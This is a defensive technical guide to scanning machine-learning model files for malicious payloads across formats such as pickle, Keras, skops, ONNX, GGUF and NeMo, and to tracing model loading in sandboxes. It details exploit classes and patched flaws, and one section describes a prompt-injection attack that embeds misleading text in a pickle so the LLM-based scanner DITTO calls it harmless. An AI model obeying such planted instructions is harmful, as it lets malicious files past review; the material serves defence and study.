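Moving `getattr` from the denylist to the allowlist would clear the YOLO models, but it would also clear attacks that use the function, and `getattr` fails Trail of Bits' second condition for a safe import. A scanner can only tell the two cases apart by checking the function's arguments and what the file does with the result. Some commercial scanners already attempt this. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page says that JFrog's scanner analyses any code it detects for signs of malicious use, because code in a model file is not always malicious.

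### How DITTO follows the use of a function

DITTO, which Qin and colleagues published in October 2026, reconstructs what a pickle would do when loaded and uses a language model to check whether that is a normal way to rebuild a model. It has four stages.

DITTO calls the same loading function that the user would call, such as `torch.load`. PyTorch unpacks the archive as usual, and DITTO intercepts each pickle stream before Python executes it. This avoids the mismatch between scanner and loader, including for the seven files that the other scanners failed on. DITTO supports six loading functions and chooses one by the file's extension unless the user specifies one. The shop should specify the loader recorded in its inventory.

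At this stage the real framework handles an untrusted file, so a flaw in how it unpacks archives could cause harm before DITTO takes over. Qin and colleagues assume that the framework is trustworthy, but Digregorio and colleagues found new flaws in loaders, which suggests that DITTO should run in a sandbox.

**Placeholders stand in for sensitive operations.** DITTO runs routine opcodes in its own version of the pickle machine. When an opcode would import, call or alter something outside an allowlist, DITTO creates a placeholder and records the operation and its inputs. Any later instruction that uses the placeholder produces another placeholder that refers to the first. In a YOLO file, one placeholder might stand for `getattr`, another for the detection layer, and a third for the result of calling `getattr` on that layer.

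The allowlist comes from PyTorch's restricted loader. DITTO uses it only to decide what needs further analysis, so a name outside the list does not mean the file is malicious. For extension opcodes, DITTO tracks changes to the registry and marks the import as unresolved, which preserves the link between the change and the function the file later calls.

**DITTO discards the routine steps.** A complete trace can contain thousands of states, each being the condition of the pickle machine after one instruction. DITTO works backwards from the sensitive calls, alterations and unresolved imports, and keeps only these and everything they depend on. For one malicious model on Hugging Face, this reduced 258 states to two, which covered the import of `eval` and its use on code supplied by the attacker.

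Over the whole benchmark, the average trace fell from 2,995 states to 404. Its length fell 88.9%, from 255,003 tokens to 28,414. (A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that language models process.) The longest trace shrank from about 11.1 million tokens, far too many for most language models, to 195,755.

**DITTO uses a language model to assess the remaining states.** The default is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose weights are public. Under the prompt's criteria, a harmless model should call functions only to load its structure and weights, and any other action counts as malicious. The language model must describe how the file uses each risky function before it gives an overall verdict of "likely benign" or "likely malicious". The user gets this reasoning and the recorded states.

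Qin and colleagues tested the design on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, first removing the third stage and then replacing the language model. Their F1 scores combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of malicious models caught, and a perfect score is 1.

| Version of DITTO | False positives | Malicious files missed | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7 | 0 | 0.966 | 4.211 |
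| Default, given the complete trace | 50 | 0 | 0.785 | 6.750 |
| With GPT-4.1-nano | 3 | 24 | 0.830 | 1.499 |
| With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.132 |

Removing the routine steps saved time and also reduced false alarms. With the complete trace, the same language model raised seven times as many, and DITTO could not finish analyzing eight files. The irrelevant detail seems to have made harmless models look suspicious.

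The choice of language model mattered even more for security. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Qin and colleagues explain that these were obvious demonstrations that did no damage, such as running a command to print a message. But the prompt had defined any such action as malicious, and a file that can run a command to print a message could also run a destructive one.

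Gemini-3.1-flash-lite made no mistakes, but the benchmark contained only 92 malicious files. Even if future attacks resemble those files, a perfect score on so few is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. A team that changes the language model should repeat the test with its own files.

Across three runs, the default version produced 20 false-positive reports, which Qin and colleagues read individually. In seven, the language model described the file's behaviour as normal but still labelled it malicious. In the other 13, the trace had too little information to show that the behaviour was harmless, and the model labelled it malicious as a precaution. A reviewer could quickly correct the first kind of error by reading the explanation, but the second would need more investigation.

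### Prompt injection against the analyzer

Using a language model also makes prompt injection possible. The recorded states include text from the pickle, so an attacker can put instructions to the language model in the file to try to make it classify the behaviour as harmless.

Qin and colleagues tried one such attack. They hid a call that runs a system command among more than 800 harmless states and added a message claiming that the operations were a standard part of starting PyTorch and warnings should be ignored. DITTO's default language model still detected the attack and flagged the message as deceptive.

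The researchers describe the test as preliminary and accept that a more sophisticated attack on a particular language model might succeed. An attacker who knew which language model a hub used could try many messages in private and upload only a file that passed. DITTO's main safeguard is that it produces the list of states without the language model, so an injected message may change the verdict, but the dangerous call stays on the list for a reviewer to find.

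That safeguard works only if somebody reads the list. A team that wants to automate the decision could add a fixed rule, such as never letting the language model clear a file that calls a function for running system commands. The default version also sends the extracted states to an outside service, so a team with confidential models would need to check how that service handles data or run the language model itself.

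### SafePickle's learned classifier

Ohayon and colleagues avoid lists of names in another way. Their scanner, SafePickle, disassembles a pickle and calculates what share of its instructions each opcode makes up. The share for opcode *i* is

*f<sub>i</sub>* = (number of times opcode *i* appears) / (total number of opcodes in the file)

The shares add up to 1, so large and small files can be compared. SafePickle passes the shares to a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples which mixtures are typical of harmless files and which are typical of malicious ones. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, performed best on the researchers' own data.

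The researchers collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face and split them between training and testing the classifiers. The random forest caught 87.5% of the malicious test files and passed 96.92% of the harmless ones. They report an F1 of 90.01%, against 62.75% for Fickling, the best of the existing scanners on this collection. The two scores were probably calculated differently. The published rates give 90.01% only as the average of the F1 for malicious files and the F1 for harmless files, while the scanners' scores match the F1 for malicious files alone. The random forest would score about 82% on malicious files alone, which is still well ahead of Fickling.

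The random forest classifier did less well when Ohayon and colleagues applied it to the collection that Kellas and colleagues had assembled for PickleBall, their restricted loader. It caught 93% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 92.55% for PickleScan. Its reported F1 was 81.22%, above PickleBall's 76.09% but below PickleScan's 86.79%. When the researchers trained the classifier on part of the PickleBall collection instead, it passed 96.15% of the harmless files, which suggests that it had originally learned patterns specific to the first collection.

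SafePickle's best results were on files designed to evade scanners. It detected all nine malicious files that the researchers recreated from Liu and colleagues' work, most of which were compressed or inside archives. It also caught all five files in a small set of working malware, where PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four. These sets are too small to give a reliable detection rate, but they include attacks that defeated the existing scanners.

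SafePickle's opcode shares do not include the names of functions, so two pickles with the same instructions get the same score, even if one calls a harmless function and the other a dangerous one. SafePickle can recognise a malicious file only if its mixture of instructions is unusual, and an attacker has some control over that mixture. Ohayon and colleagues leave tests against deliberately altered mixtures to future work, and suggest combining the classifier with a scanner that uses rules or signatures. The shop could use SafePickle's score for `detector.pt` as a reason to look more closely, but it would still need to know which functions the file calls.

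## Checking other model formats and their configuration files

The shop's other two models, `classifier.keras` and the safetensors language model, may contain no pickle, so a list of opcodes won't help with them. Depending on the format, a static check may need to look at names that the loader will turn into Python code, operations in the model's computation graph, paths to other files, and the sizes and positions that the loader relies on when it reads the data.

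### Keras files

A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive in which `config.json` describes the model's layers and a separate file holds the weights, usually in HDF5, a general format for large arrays of numbers. Each layer's entry names a Python class, its module and some settings, for example the class `Dense`, the module `keras.layers` and the number of outputs. The loader imports the class and calls it with those settings to create the layer, which is much the same import and call that Python performs when it loads a pickle.

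Keras versions 2.13 and later have a safe mode, on by default, that blocks Lambda layers containing compiled Python code. A static check should look for these layers too. It should also list every module, class and function named in `config.json`, including those inside a layer's settings, and flag any that don't belong to Keras.

Older Keras models keep everything in a single HDF5 file, normally with the extension `.h5`. Keras 3 still opens these files, with a warning. The layer descriptions are the same kind of text, but a scanner needs an HDF5 reader to reach them. It can recognise a renamed file because HDF5 files begin with a fixed byte followed by the letters HDF, as Casey and colleagues note in their rules for identifying formats.

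### Six flaws in Keras and skops

Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws by reading the source code of Keras and skops. Skops is a library for saving models made with scikit-learn, which provides classical methods such as decision trees. A `.skops` file is also a ZIP archive, and its `schema.json` describes the model as a tree of objects. Most of the flaws arose because the loader turned names in the JSON back into Python code without checking them well enough.

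CVE-2025-1550 in Keras is the simplest example. The loader imported whatever module and name the configuration gave. If the name belonged to a function instead of a layer class, the loader called it without further checks while rebuilding the model. The configuration could also supply the arguments, so an attacker could run a system command. Safe mode did not prevent this because it covered only Lambda layers.

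Keras 3.9 restricted imports to a short list of modules, mostly its own, but some of Keras's own functions are dangerous if a model file can call them. Digregorio and colleagues found that a Lambda layer could name a Keras function instead of containing code, and that one of these functions turned safe mode off. Andrey Polkovnichenko of JFrog independently found that the same weakness let a model download files. In response, the Keras developers required each named object to be of a kind that Keras can save, such as a layer, and blocked several internal functions.

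Security in skops depends partly on the user, who asks it to list the types in a file that it doesn't trust by default, then decides whether to approve them before loading the file. Two of the flaws made this list misleading, so even a careful user could have approved an unsafe file. In the first, described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1926*, skops checked an entry's module and class fields, but the loader used two other fields to decide what to fetch. In the researchers' test file, the list showed only Python's integer type, while the loader fetched the built-in functions that run code. The second, listed in OSV as *CVE-2025-54412*, affected "versions 0.11.0 and below" and let a file display a harmless module name that the loader then ignored.

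The remaining flaws came from support for older formats. Keras accepted the safe mode setting for HDF5 files but never passed it to the code that loads them, and gave no warning. When skops created a model card for a file that wasn't a ZIP archive, it silently switched to joblib, a pickle-based loader. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1925*, creating the card was enough to run an attacker's code.

| Flaw | What the library failed to check | Fix | Fixed version |
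|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | Whether a named function was a layer | Allowlist of modules | Keras 3.9 |
| CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | Which of Keras's own functions a file could call | Limits on the kind of object, and a denylist of internal functions | Keras 3.11.3 or earlier |
| CVE-2025-9905 | Lambda layers in HDF5 files | Safe mode now covers HDF5 | Keras 3.11.3 |
| CVE-2025-54413 | The field that decided which part of an object to fetch | Module and class must match the real object, and the user sees the full name | skops 0.12.0 |
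| CVE-2025-54412 | Whether the displayed module was the one in use | Module must be the real one | skops 0.12.0 |
| CVE-2025-54886 | Whether the model card's file was a pickle | User must explicitly allow pickle | skops 0.13.0 |

A scanner can make the same mistake as skops if its rules check a field that the loader ignores. Rule writers should therefore work from the loader's code, in the version the team uses, and not just from the format's documentation. For a `.skops` file, the check should read `schema.json` directly and list each entry's type, module, class and attribute. The user's approval list is a useful second source.

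### Safe mode as a security boundary

Google's open-source security team, which handled the Keras reports, declined to fix the HDF5 flaw. It told Digregorio and colleagues that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", meaning a barrier that users can rely on to contain untrusted code. The team said that a truly safe mode wasn't possible in Python for this purpose, because "models are code". It added that it did not speak for the Keras developers, who fixed the flaw.

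Later discoveries support Google's caution. HiddenLayer (2025), a security company, reported another way past safe mode on 30 July 2025, and the developers published a fix two weeks later. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) reports that Keras skipped its check on Lambda layers if safe mode was not set, which was the default when a program rebuilt a layer without the main loading function. Kodem's *CVE-2026-12481* lists 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 as the fixed versions.

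Some fixes never received a CVE. In January 2025, the Keras developers stopped the loader from accepting pickles inside NumPy weight files, a rarely used alternative to HDF5, but published no advisory. A tool that only compares the installed version with known CVEs would not have warned users about this.

Many users also run old versions. Keras 3.9.0 was the most downloaded release in the three weeks after it came out in March 2025, but the next two were from 2023, with 1.1 million downloads of 2.15.0 and 900,000 of 2.13.1. The name "safe mode" may also make users too confident. In a small survey, Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who had shared or loaded models how comfortable they would be running various loading scripts. Average comfort rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number of people worried about arbitrary code fell from 44 to eight.

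The shop should leave safe mode on because it blocks some attacks. But the shop should not treat a suspicious name in `config.json` as harmless just because safe mode is supposed to stop it.

### Graphs and templates that act during use

TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a model as a folder containing a graph, the weights and sometimes extra files. The graph lists operations, such as multiplying two arrays, and connects the output of each to the inputs of others. TensorFlow can run the graph without the Python code that defined the model, so the scanner has to examine the operations in the graph.

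Most operations only calculate, but some read or write files or communicate over a network. Digregorio and colleagues cite an attack called TensorAbuse, in which Zhu and colleagues used TensorFlow's legitimate functions to access files and send network messages while a model was making predictions. The attack did not depend on a bug, and TensorFlow's developers describe loading untrusted SavedModels as insecure, so updating the library doesn't make an unknown model safe.

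A static check of a SavedModel should list every operation, including those in functions that the main graph calls, and flag the ones that use files or the network. It can't reject all file operations because a SavedModel normally uses some to save and restore its own weights. The reviewer needs to know which file each operation would open and whether the path is fixed or comes from the model's input.

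A Keras file can also load a SavedModel through a layer called `TFSMLayer`, whose settings give the SavedModel's path. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2547* reports that Keras loaded these external models even with safe mode on, which let an attacker's code run when the user asked for a prediction. Keras 3.13.2 fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-1462. A scanner that looked only for names outside Keras would have missed `TFSMLayer`, since it is an official Keras layer. The scanner should follow the path and check the SavedModel, or flag the Keras file if the SavedModel can't be found.

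Language models also have a chat template that runs during use. This short program, written in a templating language, combines the user's messages with fixed text before the model processes them. GGUF files store the template in their metadata, while safetensors models keep it in an accompanying text file. The attacker in Düzgün's report changed the template without exploiting a software flaw, so there was nothing to patch.

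A scanner can extract the template without running it and compare it with the one from the model's original developer. The comparison is particularly useful for compressed copies from other publishers, who usually have little reason to change the template. Some changes correct mistakes, so a difference calls for review rather than automatic rejection.

### Paths that lead outside the model's folder

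ONNX models contain a graph too, and users can extend the format's standard set of operations through external libraries. A static check should list the model's operations and flag any outside the standard set. It also has to check where the weights are stored.

Large ONNX models keep their weights in separate files because a single protobuf message can't hold more than two gigabytes. The model file contains the path to each array, which the loader uses to read the numbers. If a path leads outside the model's folder, the loader may copy a private file from the user's computer into the model. An attacker could then recover the contents if the model's outputs reveal them, or if the user saves and shares the altered model.

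Two flaws from 2026 show how a check on these locations can fail. OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) describes a path that used a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another, to read files outside the folder. NVD's *CVE-2026-34446*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, concerns hard links, which give an existing file a second name that looks just like an ordinary file. ONNX tested for symbolic links but didn't count each file's names, according to OSV's *GHSA-cmw6-hcpp-c6jp* (2026).

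ONNX 1.21.0 fixed both flaws. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-34446*, the new checks include resolving each file's full path and confirming that it stays within the permitted folder. A scanner should do the same, but it should also count each file's hard links, because a hard link inside the folder passes the path check.

The same release fixed a flaw in how ONNX saves models. According to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-49114*, an attacker who could already write to the destination folder could plant a symbolic link there and make ONNX add data to another of the user's files. This requires more access than the usual attack, which only involves publishing a model, but an attacker can have that access on a shared server.

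Keras had a similar problem with weights. An HDF5 file can refer to data in another file, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026) reports that Keras followed these references when loading weights. A malicious file could therefore load a local file's contents into the model. Safe mode did not prevent this because it covers rebuilding objects, not reading weights. A check of an HDF5 file should list all external links and external storage, and reject any that the model's publisher can't explain.

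Unpacking an archive can also write files outside the intended folder. NeMo, Nvidia's framework for speech and language models, stores each model in a TAR archive, which the loader unpacks. If a file in the archive has a path that leads to a parent folder, an unsafe loader may overwrite a file elsewhere on the computer. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe extraction of NeMo archive leading to arbitrary file write* (2024) reports this flaw in NeMo versions before r2.0.0rc0.

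Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* lists warning signs in the names of archive members: references to parent folders, absolute paths, home directories, environment variables and Windows drive letters. It also warns of symbolic and hard links. A scanner can find all of these in the archive's list of members. It should read that list before unpacking anything, because unpacking a malicious archive could compromise the computer running the scanner.

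### Memory errors in GGUF readers

A GGUF file begins with a count of its arrays and metadata entries, followed by the metadata, a description of each array and finally the arrays' numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a Python function, but llama.cpp, the program it was designed for, reads it with C++ code. C++ does not automatically stop a program from reading or writing beyond the memory it has reserved, so a false size in the file can cause serious damage.

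Many of these errors begin with an integer overflow. Suppose a reader stores sizes in one byte, which can hold numbers up to 255, and a file declares 100 entries of three bytes each. The reader needs 300 bytes, but that number doesn't fit, so it wraps round to 300 − 256 = 44. The reader reserves 44 bytes and then copies in 300, overwriting the next 256 bytes of memory. An attacker who controls those bytes may be able to crash the program or run code. Real readers use much larger numbers, but they can overflow in the same way.

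OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records an overflow in llama.cpp's GGUF reader, which the developers fixed in July 2025. Their fix missed parts of the same source file, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* describes a second overflow there. Until version b8146 fixed it, a model could write at least 528 bytes beyond the reserved memory.

The code that loads a model's vocabulary had a different number-handling flaw. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-49847*, it converted a very large length to a smaller number type before checking it. The converted value passed the check, but the program then copied the original amount of data. Version b5662 fixed the flaw.

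An error in reading a model file can leak data even if it doesn't run code. *Bleeding Llama* describes a flaw of the same name in Ollama, a popular program for running language models locally. The flaw let outsiders read memory beyond the reserved area without logging in. The paper estimates that roughly 300,000 servers on the internet are potentially vulnerable and gives Ollama 0.17.1 as the fix.

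A static check can catch many malformed files even if it wasn't written to detect a particular flaw. It should calculate every size using arithmetic that can't overflow, then confirm that each array lies inside the file and doesn't overlap another. It should also check that names and vocabulary entries have reasonable lengths and that the declared number of items can fit in the available space. Any bytes after the last array should be flagged.

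The scanner's own reader needs the same care. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) reported several flaws in llama.cpp's GGUF readers, including the Python version, that could cause effects ranging from reading the wrong memory to using up all of it. A scanner that uses one of these readers has the same flaws, so the team should keep the reader up to date and limit the memory it can use.

### How safe weights came with unsafe settings

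A model in safetensors format still needs separate settings that describe its structure. In January 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported that three libraries handled these settings unsafely: NeMo; Uni2TS, which Salesforce uses for forecasting models; and FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. Uni2TS and FlexTok worked only with safetensors files.

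All three libraries passed a model's settings to Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains. Hydra's `instantiate` function creates an object of the class named in the `_target_` entry, using the other settings as arguments. A training program might use it to choose an optimizer, the component that adjusts the weights, and set its learning rate.

However, `instantiate` accepts anything that Python can call, not just classes. In an example from Hydra's documentation, it receives the name of Python's `len` function and a list of three numbers, and returns 3. The three libraries only needed to create a few of their own classes, but they allowed the model file to name any function, including those that run code.

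The settings reached Hydra by different routes:

- **NeMo** read them from a YAML file, another plain-text format, inside the model's archive. Unit 42 believes that this flaw had existed since at least 2020.
- **Uni2TS** read them from `config.json`. Hugging Face's software normally passes simple values from this file to a fixed set of classes, but Uni2TS had added its own step that sent one value to Hydra.
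- **FlexTok** read them from either `config.json` or the metadata in the safetensors header. That metadata can contain only text, so FlexTok first converted it into Python values. The conversion couldn't run arbitrary code, but the call to Hydra that followed could.

Unit 42 had found no malicious models using these flaws by December 2025, but the possible exposure was considerable. Hugging Face had over 700 models in NeMo's format in January 2026, and Unit 42 counted almost 50 libraries that used Hydra in some way, out of more than 100 that supported models on the hub. A library that uses Hydra isn't necessarily vulnerable, since it may only load settings that its own developers wrote, so each one needs checking.

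Palo Alto Networks told the developers about the flaws in April 2025. FlexTok's developers updated their code that June, adding an allowlist of classes and a warning to load models only from trusted sources. Salesforce added an allowlist and stricter validation to Uni2TS on 31 July, and later published the flaw as CVE-2026-22584. Nvidia fixed NeMo's flaw, CVE-2025-23304, in version 2.3.2.

### Checking what a name resolves to

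NeMo's fix first searches the settings for every `_target_`, including nested ones, because Hydra also creates nested objects and a harmless top-level object could contain a harmful call. The fix then compares the beginning of each target's name with an allowlist of packages, such as NeMo's own and PyTorch.

The beginning of a name is not enough to identify a function, because Python modules often import other modules. If a NeMo module has imported a module for running system commands, a name that starts with NeMo's package can still refer to a function that runs those commands. A denylist that compares whole names has the same problem, because one function can have several names.

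NeMo therefore looks up each name that passes the first check and tests whether the object it finds is a subclass of an expected class and comes from a module on an expected list. A system function fails this test even if the path to it begins with NeMo's name. The fix needs both the first check and this test, because looking up an object means importing it, which can run code.

A static scanner can't fully copy this method, because that would require importing the objects, which a static scanner doesn't do. It can compare each full name with a list of classes the library is known to use and flag any name that isn't listed. Palo Alto Networks describes a broader rule for its own scanner, which flags any model whose metadata contains Hydra targets with potentially suspicious code. The stricter list would produce more alarms when developers add classes, but it wouldn't depend on recognising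 suspicious code.

Hydra's developers also added a denylist in version 1.3.4 that blocks some dangerous functions. NVD's *CVE-2026-68508* lists earlier versions as vulnerable when a program passes them untrusted settings. The developers say that the denylist is incomplete and that 1.3.4 still requires trusted settings. Updating Hydra without changing the calling library therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

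The stronger protection comes with version 1.4, which was still a release candidate in November 2026. Hydra's *Execution whitelist* explains that a program can give `instantiate` an allowlist of permitted functions and classes. The list must come from the program's own trusted code, because an attacker who could edit it through a model file could permit the functions needed for the attack. Permitting a function also permits anything it can do with arguments from the file. Programs can still run 1.4 without an allowlist, but Hydra plans to make developers either supply one or explicitly turn the checks off in version 1.5.

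NeMo users need more than the 2025 fix, because the UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) reported three more high-severity flaws in the framework in June 2026. One of them lets an attacker run code through unsafe deserialization in versions before 2.7.3, according to *CVE-2026-24228* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A scan of a NeMo archive should cover the member names, the YAML settings and the weights, which may be stored in a PyTorch file with its own pickle.

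### Two models from the shop

Suppose the scanner opens `classifier.keras` and confirms that it is a ZIP archive with no suspicious member names. Its `config.json` lists 12 layers. Eleven are standard Keras layers with no functions hidden in their settings, and none of them is a `TFSMLayer`. The twelfth is a Lambda layer containing compiled code, which the publisher says divides each pixel's brightness by 255.

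The explanation is plausible, since image models often need input in the range from 0 to 1. But the scanner can't confirm it from the layer's name, and Keras won't load the layer while safe mode is on. A developer in a hurry might turn safe mode off. A better solution, which doesn't need the publisher's code, is to build the 12 layers in the shop's own code, using Keras's standard `Rescaling` layer for the brightness, and load only the weights from the file.

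The weights still need a check for external links, because safe mode doesn't cover them. Keras 3.15.0 is a better choice for the shop than 3.12.3, which fixes the most recent Lambda flaw but is older than the 3.13.2 release that fixes `TFSMLayer`. The team would record 3.15.0 in the inventory and use it for the dynamic run.

For the language model, the scanner starts with the safetensors header. The first eight bytes give the header's length, say 24,000 bytes. If the header lists the last array as ending 3,000,000,000 bytes into the data, the whole file should be 8 + 24,000 + 3,000,000,000 = 3,000,024,008 bytes long. The scanner confirms the file's size and checks that the arrays have no gaps or overlaps. The header's metadata contains only one short entry, the name of the framework that saved the file.

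The scanner then reads `config.json`, which should contain numbers, such as how many layers the model has, and the name of a standard architecture. It checks for a `_target_` entry, file paths and `auto_map`, the entry that Hugging Face's Transformers library uses to connect a model to Python files in its repository. If it finds an `auto_map`, the team has to review those files as code or choose a model that doesn't need them.

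In this example, `config.json` contains only simple values, and Transformers loads the model with one of its own classes. The chat template matches the original developer's. The static scan is therefore enough, provided that the installed version of Transformers has no known flaw that the file could trigger. The scan might not be enough if the shop loaded the same files with another library, which might treat one of the values as a function name.

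### What to check in each format

| Format | What a file may be able to do | What a static check looks for | Example of a patched flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras `.keras` | Import classes and functions, run code in Lambda layers, load a SavedModel | Names outside Keras, Lambda layers, `TFSMLayer`, external links in the weights | CVE-2025-1550, fixed in Keras 3.9 |
| Keras HDF5 | Run code in Lambda layers, read other local files | The same items, extracted with an HDF5 reader | CVE-2025-9905, fixed in Keras 3.11.3 |
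| TensorFlow SavedModel | Use files or the network during predictions | File and network operations, and the paths they use | CVE-2026-1462, fixed in Keras 3.13.2 |
| skops | Create objects and fetch their attributes or methods | Every type, module, class and attribute in `schema.json` | CVE-2025-54413, fixed in skops 0.12.0 |
| ONNX | Read weights from other files, use added operations | Non-standard operations, paths outside the folder, links | CVE-2026-34446, fixed in ONNX 1.21.0 |
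| GGUF | Trigger memory errors, change prompts through the chat template | False sizes and positions, unexplained bytes, altered templates | CVE-2026-27940, fixed in llama.cpp b8146 |
| Safetensors with `config.json` | Supply settings that a library may turn into function calls | Header errors, unusual metadata, `_target_`, `auto_map` | CVE-2026-22584, fixed in Uni2TS in July 2025 |
| NeMo archive | Write outside its folder, call functions through Hydra, load a pickle | Member names and links, every `_target_`, the weights file inside | CVE-2025-23304, fixed in NeMo 2.3.2 |

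## Loading a model in a sandbox and watching it

A static scan of the shop's `detector.pt` lists the functions that the file would call, while a dynamic scan loads the file and records what those calls do to the computer. This works because a program has to make a request to the operating system, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or use the network, and a tracing tool can log each request.

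In PyTorch's *SECURITY.md*, the developers advise users to run untrusted models in an isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine.

### Preparing and running the test

1. Create a new environment with the versions of Python, the framework and the other libraries that the project will use.
2. Keep real credentials, customer data and shared folders out of it.
3. Cut it off from the internet and from the organisation's own network.
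4. Import the libraries and finish any other start-up work, then begin tracing.
5. Load the model as its documentation says, and give it a realistic input.
6. Stop tracing, save the record outside the environment and compare it with the behaviour of harmless models.
7. Delete the environment, even if nothing looked wrong.

A sandbox can miss an attack if it lacks a library the model needs. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* introduces ModelShield, a dynamic scanner that at first missed five known malicious models because its environment lacked packages they needed. It detected all five after the researchers installed the packages. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* excludes 10,815 of 88,789 files (12%) from RE-MOAT's results because of missing libraries. A run that ends in a missing-library error should therefore count as inconclusive.

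The log records blocked connection attempts, but code that needs to download its next part will get no further. A stand-in server on a closed network can reveal more of the attack. Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, ran such a server to answer the reverse shells in their test files and then close them. Fake credentials in the usual folders can also reveal more. On a rented cloud machine, the team should also block the provider's metadata service, a local address that can give real credentials to any program that requests them.

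The publisher's instructions may tell users to turn off a protection such as Keras's safe mode or PyTorch's restricted loader. Following them in the sandbox makes sense because a victim would do the same. The RE-MOAT tests ran with both protections off. With the protections on, a run might show only that the loader refused the file.

Importing a large library produces many system calls, so tracing should start after the imports. RE-MOAT's control program sends one signal just before the loading call and another just after it, and the tracer ignores everything before the first signal or after the second.

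The last step matters because an attack can change the environment. One attack in RE-MOAT's tests created a Python file that took the place of a widely used library. If the team reused that environment, the next model would load the attacker's file and appear malicious itself.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own view of the file system, the running processes and the network, so the program normally can't see anything else on the host. But all the containers on a machine share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that carries out system calls, so code that exploits a kernel flaw may be able to escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is separated from the host by a layer of software called the hypervisor. NIST's *Application Container Security Guide* treats the virtual machine as the stronger boundary.

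A container's isolation also depends on its settings. SecureLayer7's *Containers* advises users to remove unneeded privileges, avoid "privileged mode" and not give the container access to risky host folders. In the documentation for TorchServe, a program that makes models available over a network, PyTorch warns that loading an untrusted model archive inside a container does not guarantee isolation.

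A container may be enough if the model comes from a known publisher and the machine holds nothing valuable. A virtual machine is better if the publisher is unknown, a static scan has found something suspicious, or the host stores important data or runs other people's work. A virtual machine is also the practical choice for testing a model on Windows from a Linux computer.

A container can also run inside a virtual machine, which makes the virtual machine the outer boundary and the container an easily replaced environment. Nambiar and colleagues ran Docker, a common container program, in a cloud virtual machine with 32 GB of memory. Neither boundary stops a model from using up the resources inside it, so the sandbox also needs limits. ModelShield caps processor time, memory, open files and the number of new processes, and allows each model up to 300 seconds.

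### Reading a trace

The usual tracing tool on Linux is strace. It pauses the program at each system call and writes a line with the process number, the call's name, its arguments and, after an equals sign, the result. A result of −1 means the call failed. When a program opens a file or creates a socket (an endpoint for network communication), the result is a number that identifies it in later lines.

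These lines are shortened from traces that Nambiar and colleagues published. The first three are from a harmless model and the others are from malicious ones.

| Line | What the process did | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| `newfstatat(".../torch/_tensor.py") = 0` | Looked up the details of a PyTorch library file | Normal |
| `socket(AF_INET6, SOCK_STREAM) = 3` | Created a socket, without contacting anyone | Normal on its own |
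| `bind(3, "::1") = 0` | Attached the socket to the computer's own address | Normal |
| `connect(4, "169.254.169.254", port 53) = 0` | Contacted the cloud machine's name server, which finds the addresses of websites | Suspicious if all the model's files are already on disk |
| `execve("/bin/sh", ...)` | Started a shell, which runs typed commands | Abnormal |
| `execve("/usr/bin/cat", [... "/home/sandbox/.aws/secrets"]) = 0` | Started a program to print a file of cloud credentials | Abnormal |

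Loading a harmless model may create a socket because of the libraries that load with it. In one case, the RE-MOAT researchers traced the socket call to a networking library that ran a small test when Python imported it. Their tool had imported the library before it began tracing, so it did not report the socket.

One malicious model that ModelShield found on Hugging Face shows how an attack looks in a longer trace. The repository claimed to hold a language model that would need about 300 MB of weights, but the file was only 10.2 kB. People had downloaded the model 108 times in three days. Loading began normally. Python opened the file, unpacked it into a temporary folder and read two system files, including `/etc/passwd`, which lists the computer's users. A system library read that list as part of a routine user lookup, though the read can look alarming in a trace. Python then read the last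 110 bytes of the pickle and created a new process, which started a shell that tried to connect to an outside server. The shell then wrote two error messages, so the connection probably failed, but the attempt was already in the log.

strace relies on ptrace, a Linux debugging feature that slows the program down because control keeps switching between the program and the tracer. RE-MOAT uses ptrace as well. ModelShield instead uses eBPF, which runs small recording programs inside the kernel. This is usually faster, and the ModelShield researchers say that the monitored process can't see it. For a single model, strace's simplicity probably matters more than its speed.

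### Comparing the trace with normal behaviour

RE-MOAT compares each action with an allowlist for the framework and the stage of use. These are the main entries in three of its lists:

| Stage | Files it may read | Programs it may start | Other permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch loading | Python's folders and the model's folder | None | Writing to PyTorch's temporary folder, printing messages, checking the time |
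| Keras loading | The same, plus memory information and some system libraries | `uname`, which reports the type of system | Printing messages, requesting system information |
| TensorFlow prediction | The same as PyTorch, plus processor information and some system libraries | Mainly `uname` | Printing messages, changing memory protection |

One list shared by all frameworks would be less useful than a separate list for each, because Keras normally starts `uname` while loading a model, whereas PyTorch should not start any program.

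According to *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, the lists came from running 600 harmless models that the researchers generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. An analyst checked each new kind of action before allowing it, which took between ten minutes and three hours. Together, the finished lists have 27 distinct entries. The researchers estimate that an experienced analyst could add a new framework in one or two working days.

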